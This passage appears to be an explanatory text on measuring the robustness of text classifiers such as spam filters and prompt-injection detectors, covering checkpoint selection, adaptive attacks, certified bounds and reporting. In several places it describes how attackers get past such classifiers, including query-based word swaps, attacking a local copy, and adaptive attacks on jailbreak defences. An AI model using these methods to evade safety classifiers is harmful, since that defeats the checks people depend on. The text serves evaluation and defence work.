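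Biswas puts most emphasis on another result, that the detectors gave the attacks they missed an average probability of at least 99% of being harmless. Much of this confidence follows from the thresholds, which were between 0.004 and 0.028. A detector with a threshold of 0.028 misses an attack only if it gives the text less than a 2.8% probability of being an attack, so its confidence in every miss must be above 97.2%. The result is a good reason not to treat a low score as proof of safety, but it is little help in judging whether one checkpoint is better than another.

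### Choosing one checkpoint from many

In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) tested training methods against attacks that the models had not trained on. In one experiment, they fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3-large on ordinary snippets from the Redwood project's injury data, adding adversarial changes either to the embeddings or to an inner layer of the network. They did not train it on any adversarial text, but tested it on adversarial snippets that people had written for the project.

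Casper and colleagues varied the size of the changes and tested several checkpoints from each run. They plotted each checkpoint's AUC on ordinary snippets against its AUC on adversarial ones, both measured as differences from the starting model. They focused on the *Pareto frontier*, the checkpoints that no other checkpoint beats on one measure without doing worse on the other. Changes to the inner layer improved the area under this frontier by 1.1% more than changes to the embeddings, mainly among checkpoints that balanced the two measures well.

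The frontier shows that good checkpoints existed, but a developer would have had to find one without seeing the adversarial test snippets. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest AUC on ordinary snippets would not have worked well, because every other checkpoint on the frontier is at least as robust. Casper and colleagues also chose which layer to change for its clean and robust performance, so a developer would have needed some measure of robustness for that decision too.

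Their other experiments show how much the choice can matter. When image classifiers were trained against small pixel changes, some checkpoints were more robust to 18 unseen attacks than before this training, but most were less robust. In a text-generating language model, some combinations of settings and stopping times strengthened a hidden response that the researchers had planted and hoped to remove.

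The Redwood data would allow a fair test of checkpoint selection on text. Its validation data includes manual attacks and paraphrases of them, which should count as one family. Casper and colleagues' classifiers had trained on neither. A developer could use this family to choose a checkpoint, then test it on the tool-assisted rewrites. Comparing it with the checkpoint that does best on the rewrites would show how much robustness the developer lost by choosing without the test attacks.

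The same test would give a fairer comparison of training methods. A method whose checkpoints vary widely can produce an impressive frontier because a few checkpoints happen to do well on the test attacks. Casper and colleagues say that changing the inner layer was less predictable than ordinary adversarial training and took more effort to set up. If a developer had to choose one checkpoint per method in advance, the inner-layer method might lose some of its advantage.

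## What a robustness claim can rest on after early stopping

The robustness a developer can claim for a checkpoint depends on which messages and attacks they used to test it, and on whether those tests influenced which checkpoint they chose. The evidence on certified bounds and attack budgets comes from text classifiers, but the standards for adaptive attacks and the best-documented case of an unfair comparison between training methods come mostly from work on images.

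### From a validation score to a proof

Suppose the spam provider has picked one of 24 checkpoints. The table lists the strongest claim that each kind of result would justify, using invented figures.

| Result | Strongest justified sentence |
|---|---|
| The validation score that decided the choice | Of 24 checkpoints, this one caught the most attacked validation messages. |
| New messages, attacked in the same way as in training | The filter catches about 66% of messages like these under this word-swap attack, with up to 5,000 queries per message. |
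| New messages, attacked with a family that played no part in training or selection | The filter catches about 49% of messages like these under one look-alike-character attack that had no influence on it. |
| An adaptive attack on the chosen checkpoint | Against attackers who know the filter and can make 25,000 queries per message, it catches at most about 27%. |
| A certified bound | For 23% of the test messages, no combination of the listed synonyms can get the message past the filter. |

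The validation score can't justify a forecast of how the filter will perform, because early stopping selects the checkpoint with the best score, and that score is partly luck. Testing the filter on new messages removes this problem, but the result covers only one attack. The result on look-alike characters doesn't show that the filter is "robust to unseen attacks" either, since it covers only one unseen attack.

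An attack can also be new in only some respects. Fomin points out that the developers of TaskTracker, a prompt injection detector, held out types of attack from training but drew their training and test texts from the same datasets, so their results can't show how well the detector would work on text from a new source.

Attacks and proofs bound the true figure from opposite sides. For a fixed set of messages and allowed changes,

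$$\text{certified accuracy}\;\le\;\text{true robust accuracy}\;\le\;\text{accuracy under any one attack}$$

Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on true robust accuracy because attacks can miss errors, while certified accuracy is a lower bound because a proof can fail even when no allowed change causes an error. The provider can combine the two figures only if they refer to the same allowed changes. For example, a certificate that covers only synonym substitutions gives no lower bound on robustness against spammers who can also add text.

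### Attacking the chosen checkpoint

An adaptive attack is designed or tuned against the finished model and its defence. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) consider any evaluation fundamentally flawed if it doesn't seriously try to defeat the defence. They ask developers to state the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge in advance, and to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works.

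A developer may keep a small secret only if it is easy to replace and nobody can work it out by querying the system. The spam filter's threshold would not qualify, because a spammer can estimate it by watching which trial messages arrive.

Carlini and colleagues also warn against testing only with the attack used in training, even if that attack is the strongest one known, because the model has adapted to it. They recommend several checks on whether an attack is working properly:

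- Doubling the number of search steps should not raise the success rate. If it does, the search had not finished.
- Allowing larger changes should never lower the success rate. With unlimited changes the attack should always succeed, since it could replace the whole message with an ordinary one.
- An attack that uses the model's weights should do at least as well as one that sees only its answers. If it does worse, the model is probably masking its gradients.

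The last check is less decisive on text, because a gradient only roughly predicts the effect of replacing one word with another. Carlini and colleagues stress that a useless defence could pass every item on their list.

A year later, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, examined how developers had applied such advice. Almost no new defences came with adaptive tests in 2017, but a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. They picked thirteen defences from leading conferences, none of them for text, and found attacks that reduced the accuracy of every one to well below the reported figure. Most added no robustness.

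The developers had often reused an attack designed to defeat an earlier defence, without adapting it to their own. In one of the thirteen defences, for example, each layer of the network passes on only its largest values and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the input alters which values are passed on, and this masks the gradient. An attack that relies on gradients will fail against this defence however long it runs, but one that only compares the model's scores may succeed.

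Tramèr and colleagues used only well-known tools, and their attacks were simpler than the ones the developers had tried. But no single attack would have worked on all thirteen defences, and they conclude that adaptive testing can't be automated. A claim that a model "withstood adaptive attacks" therefore means little without details of who attacked the model, what they knew and how long they spent. Fomin cites work from 2025 in which adaptive attacks also got past twelve recent defences of language models against jailbreaks and prompt injection.

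Early stopping also requires the testers to attack the checkpoint that the provider will deploy, because an attack tuned to epoch 8 may work poorly on epoch 5 and make that checkpoint look more robust than it is. If the provider then switches to another checkpoint because of the result, the attack has become part of the validation, and the new checkpoint needs a new adaptive attack.

### What outside tests of released classifiers measure

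Anyone can test a classifier once its developer has released it. Fomin compared the malicious-prompt detectors described earlier with two released safety classifiers, PromptGuard 2 and LlamaGuard, after setting them all to flag the same share of harmless prompts. Fomin's detectors caught more of the attacks hidden in documents and in the output of an agent's tools. The test was independent only for the two released classifiers, because the other detectors were Fomin's own.

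It also used fixed collections of prompts, so it didn't measure resistance to attackers who adapt. Fomin contrasts this with work like *Constitutional Classifiers*, which had people deliberately try to break the system (red-teaming) to prepare it for the worst attackers.

### Certified training against word substitutions

A proof of robustness has to cover every allowed version of a text, and there are usually far too many to test. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, let an attacker replace each word of a film review with a similar word from a fixed list. The median review had $10^{31}$ versions.

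A proof can cover every version of a message that the listed word substitutes allow without testing each one. Suppose a filter gives each word a score and blocks any message whose scores add up to more than 3. In "free prize", "free" scores 2.4, and its listed substitutes "gratis" and "complimentary" score 2.1 and 1.9. "Prize" scores 2.0, and its substitute "award" scores 1.4. The lowest possible total is 1.9 + 1.4 = 3.3, so the filter blocks all six versions.

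*Interval bound propagation* extends this to neural networks. It starts with the lowest and highest values that each coordinate of a word's embedding can take across the listed substitutes. From these it calculates limits for every number in the next layer, and continues layer by layer until it has an upper limit on the loss. If even the worst values within the limits give the right label, no combination of the listed substitutes can change that label.

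The limits are often wider than necessary. Suppose two numbers inside the network both lie between 1 and 3 and are always equal, because they depend on the same word. Their difference is always 0, but the method uses only the two ranges, so it allows anything from −2 to 2. This extra width grows from layer to layer.

Jia and colleagues therefore train the network to keep the limits tight, by minimising

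$$(1-\kappa)\,f(z,\theta)+\kappa\,u(z,\theta)$$

where $f$ is the ordinary loss on example $z$, $u$ is the upper limit on its loss under any allowed substitution, and $\kappa$ sets the balance. The loss in adversarial training may be lower than the true worst case, whereas $u$ may be higher.

The table shows the results for a small convolutional network. The search attack keeps a population of altered reviews and repeatedly changes and combines them.

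| Training | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under the search attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89% | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| With added copies containing random swaps | not given | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| Certified | 81% | 75.0% | 74.2% |

The true robust accuracy on these 1,000 reviews must lie between 74.2% and 75.0% for the network with certified training, but could be anywhere between 0.3% and 35.2% for the one trained on random swaps. For the second network, a stronger attack might have found many more errors, or the limits might be too loose to prove much.

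Calculating the certificates for 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while the search attack took over three hours. A developer could therefore calculate certified accuracy at every checkpoint and use it for early stopping. A proof that no listed substitution changes a message's label holds however the developer chose the model. But the share of messages with a proof is still measured on a sample, and the developer needs new messages to estimate it fairly. Carlini and colleagues similarly point out that proofs in general cover only the examples someone has checked, not those that arrive later.

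The guarantee is also narrow. Each word had at most eight substitutes, and the attacker could not add or delete words, so it does not cover a spammer who writes "f r e e" or adds a sentence. Certified training lowered accuracy on unattacked reviews by 8 points. It also works poorly with large models. According to *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022), the limits become too loose to use with BERT.

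If a text is short and few changes are allowed, a developer can test every allowed version. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) describes such checks for synonym and character substitutions. These checks revealed weaknesses in adversarial training.

### Certificates from voting

*Randomised smoothing* works with larger models because it treats the classifier as a black box. The classifier labels many randomly altered copies of a text, and the method returns the most common label. *CluCERT* (2025) describes a version that replaces some words with similar ones, while *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) deletes words or word fragments at random. With deletion, two texts that differ in only a few words produce many of the same shortened copies, so a label that leads by a wide margin for one text must also be the most common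 for the other.

The method certifies that up to a certain number of edits, including insertions and deletions, can't change the label. Because the program estimates the votes from a sample, this guarantee holds only at a stated confidence level. Huang and colleagues tested the method with RoBERTa on spam emails, reviews and news. They used 1,000 copies to classify a text and another 4,000 to certify it, so a provider would have to run the filter a thousand times on every incoming message. The certificate applies only to the vote, not to a single ordinary run of the same checkpoint.

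Smoothing can also reduce accuracy. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention*, which proposes a rival method, reports that one earlier smoothing method cut accuracy on unattacked texts from 96% to 82%. Huang and colleagues' method was at most 2 points less accurate than earlier smoothing methods.

They also report that the median number of texts covered by a certificate grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. For a message of 200 tokens with a vocabulary of 50,000, that corresponds to only about five more permitted edits, because each extra edit multiplies the number of covered texts by several million.

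Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the number of edits is only a proxy for whether meaning is preserved. A paraphrase of a spam message can change every word and still be spam, but that many edits put it far outside the guarantee. Adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a review, yet the guarantee would require the classifier to keep the original label, which would now be wrong.

### How early stopping distorts comparisons

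Early stopping can make one training method look better than another when the only difference is which checkpoint each developer kept. The best-known case is TRADES on images. Its published robust error of 43.4% came from an early checkpoint, and researchers saw it as a substantial improvement over ordinary PGD training. When Rice and colleagues also stopped PGD training early, PGD's robust error was 43.2%.

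Their PGD model had an error of 51.4% at the end of training. Someone who compared that final model with the early TRADES checkpoint would have seen an advantage of 8.0 points for TRADES. The calculation splits that advantage into two parts:

$$\underbrace{51.4-43.4}_{8.0}\;=\;\underbrace{(51.4-43.2)}_{\text{stopping early: }8.2}\;+\;\underbrace{(43.2-43.4)}_{\text{training method: }-0.2}$$

All of the apparent gain came from stopping early.

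Even the remaining 0.2-point gap reflects the attacks as well as the training methods, because the 43.4% and the 43.2% were measured with slightly different attacks. When both methods were tested with the same attack, PGD training was 1.1 points ahead under the TRADES developers' attack and 1.8 points ahead under the somewhat stronger one that Rice and colleagues wrote. Differences between training runs could account for a point or two, so these gaps are too small to establish PGD training as the better method, but they do show that TRADES's claimed advantage had disappeared.

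A measured robust error depends on the training method, how the developer selected the model and the attack. If two results differ in more than one of these, nobody can tell which one caused the gap. To compare training methods, a developer has to use the same selection procedure, attack and attack budget for every method.

For a text classifier, the same selection procedure means the same validation messages, the same number of checkpoints and settings to choose from, and the same rule for ties. The same attack budget means the same limit on queries per message and the same effort spent adapting the attack. The attacks themselves may have to differ, since Tramèr and colleagues found that an attack suited to one defence often fails on another.

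If a later attack has cut a defence's accuracy from 99% to 80%, Carlini and colleagues want researchers to compare new defences with the 80% figure. For text classifiers, the choice of attack can affect measured robustness far more than the training method does, as the gap between TextFooler and A2T showed. A developer who compares a new result with a rival's figure from an older paper may therefore be measuring a difference between attacks rather than between training methods.

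### Why the attack budget belongs in the claim

Howe and colleagues found that attacks on text classifiers succeeded more often the more computation they used, and that the rise was smooth. This held for ordinary classifiers and for adversarially trained ones. They describe the trend with a straight line:

$$\log_{10}\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}=a\log_{10}\kappa+b$$

Here $\rho$ is the attack success rate, $\kappa$ is the amount of computation the attack uses, and $a$ and $b$ are constants for a given model and attack. Every tenfold increase in $\kappa$ multiplies the odds of success by $10^a$. If $a$ is 0.5 and an attack succeeds on 2% of messages with some amount of computation, it would succeed on about 6%, 17% and 39% with 10, 100 and 1,000 times as much.

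The provider could truthfully report any of these four figures, and a reader who didn't know the budget would draw very different conclusions from each. The provider should therefore report the success rate at several budgets. If the rate is still rising at the largest budget, the attack has failed the doubling check, and the last figure reflects only how large a budget the provider could run.

Adversarial training increases the computation an attack needs to succeed. On the spam task, an attack using a millionth of the model's pretraining compute succeeded about half the time before adversarial training and less than 10% of the time after a small amount of it.

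But attackers can use more computation too. Howe and colleagues calculated how much computation an attacker needs for a 2% success rate as the defender uses more for adversarial training. At every model size, doubling the defender's computation less than doubled what the attacker needed. If the attacker needs 40% more, for example, an attacker who had been succeeding 2% of the time and also doubles their computation will now succeed more often. The defender fared even worse when the attack differed from the one used in training.

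Larger models were harder to attack for a given amount of training relative to their size. Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders could eventually gain the advantage if this trend continues, though none of their models had reached that point. Their calculations compare the compute needed to attack a single message with the compute used for training, which is done once and protects every message.

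Limiting an attacker's queries to a filter doesn't limit their computation. A provider can block accounts that send thousands of trial messages, but a spammer can train a similar filter on their own computer and attack that for as long as they like. Some of the resulting messages will also fool the real filter. A robustness claim should therefore state separately how many queries the testers made to the filter itself and how much computation they used elsewhere.

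### No failures in 1,000 trials

A developer may test a classifier many times and find no failures. Suppose the filter misses a share $p$ of some population of messages, and the provider draws $n$ messages from it at random. The chance of seeing no misses is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that would still produce such a clean result 5% of the time satisfies

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

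With no misses in 1,000 messages, the provider can say with 95% confidence that the filter misses less than about 0.3% of messages like these. The formula assumes independent draws. If the 1,000 messages came from 50 campaigns and the filter tends to catch all of a campaign or none of it, $n$ is closer to 50 and the bound is about 6%.

The bound applies to messages drawn at random, but an attacker chooses messages deliberately. The 20-word message described earlier has almost four quadrillion versions. If one in a billion gets past the filter, about 3.7 million do, yet a random sample of a thousand versions would have only a one-in-a-million chance of including any of them. A spammer who sees the filter's confidence score may find one within a few hundred queries by changing one word at a time and keeping the changes that lower the score.

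Carlini and colleagues give a similar example. A system that fails one time in a billion has less than a 0.1% chance of failing even once in a million random tests. An attacker who searches for failures can distinguish this system from one that never fails.

The Redwood injury classifier missed almost no ordinary injurious snippets, but contractors with a rewriting tool kept finding failures. Results on ordinary and adversarial tests can therefore differ widely.

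The provider can also apply the formula to attacked messages. If a given attack fails on all of 1,000 new messages, it would probably succeed on fewer than 0.3% of similar ones. That bound holds only for that attack at that budget. Trying more attacks on each message can give a very different result, as Khan and P found with their 34 strings.

### A model reporting statement

A statement about the spam filter should give readers enough detail to see which tests influenced the choice of checkpoint and which did not. The provider could publish something like this, again with invented figures:

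| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Purpose and threat model | The filter blocks English-language spam. Attackers may reword a message or add text, but the message must still be spam to a human reader. They know how the filter works. |
| Data | The provider grouped messages by campaign and split the groups into training, validation and test sets before attacking any of them. |
| Training attacks | Word swaps, and strings added at the end of the message. |
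| Selection data | 1,000 spam messages, attacked anew at every checkpoint with paraphrases and with strings added at the beginning, at up to 1,000 queries each. A further 2,000 legitimate messages set each checkpoint's threshold so that it blocked 1% of them. |
| Checkpoints compared | 24, from three runs of eight epochs with different random seeds. The provider tried no other settings. It kept the checkpoint that caught the most spam under the more damaging validation attack. That score was 61% and is probably too high. |
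| Final test | Run once, on 1,000 new spam messages and 2,000 new legitimate ones. The filter blocked 1.2% of legitimate mail. It caught 96% of unattacked spam, 66% under word swaps and 49% under look-alike characters, with up to 5,000 queries per message. Each spam figure has a standard error of at most 1.6 points. |
| Adaptive attack | Two outside engineers had the weights, code and threshold for ten working days. On 200 of the test messages, the filter caught 43% at 1,000 queries per message, 34% at 5,000 and 27% at 25,000. The standard errors are 3 to 4 points. The catch rate was still falling at the largest budget. |
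| Label check | Three people read 200 of the messages that got through, and judged 188 to be spam still. |
| Not tested | Other languages, text inside images, rewrites by working spammers, budgets above 25,000 queries, and changes in tactics after release. The filter has no certificate, so the provider claims no minimum level of robustness. |
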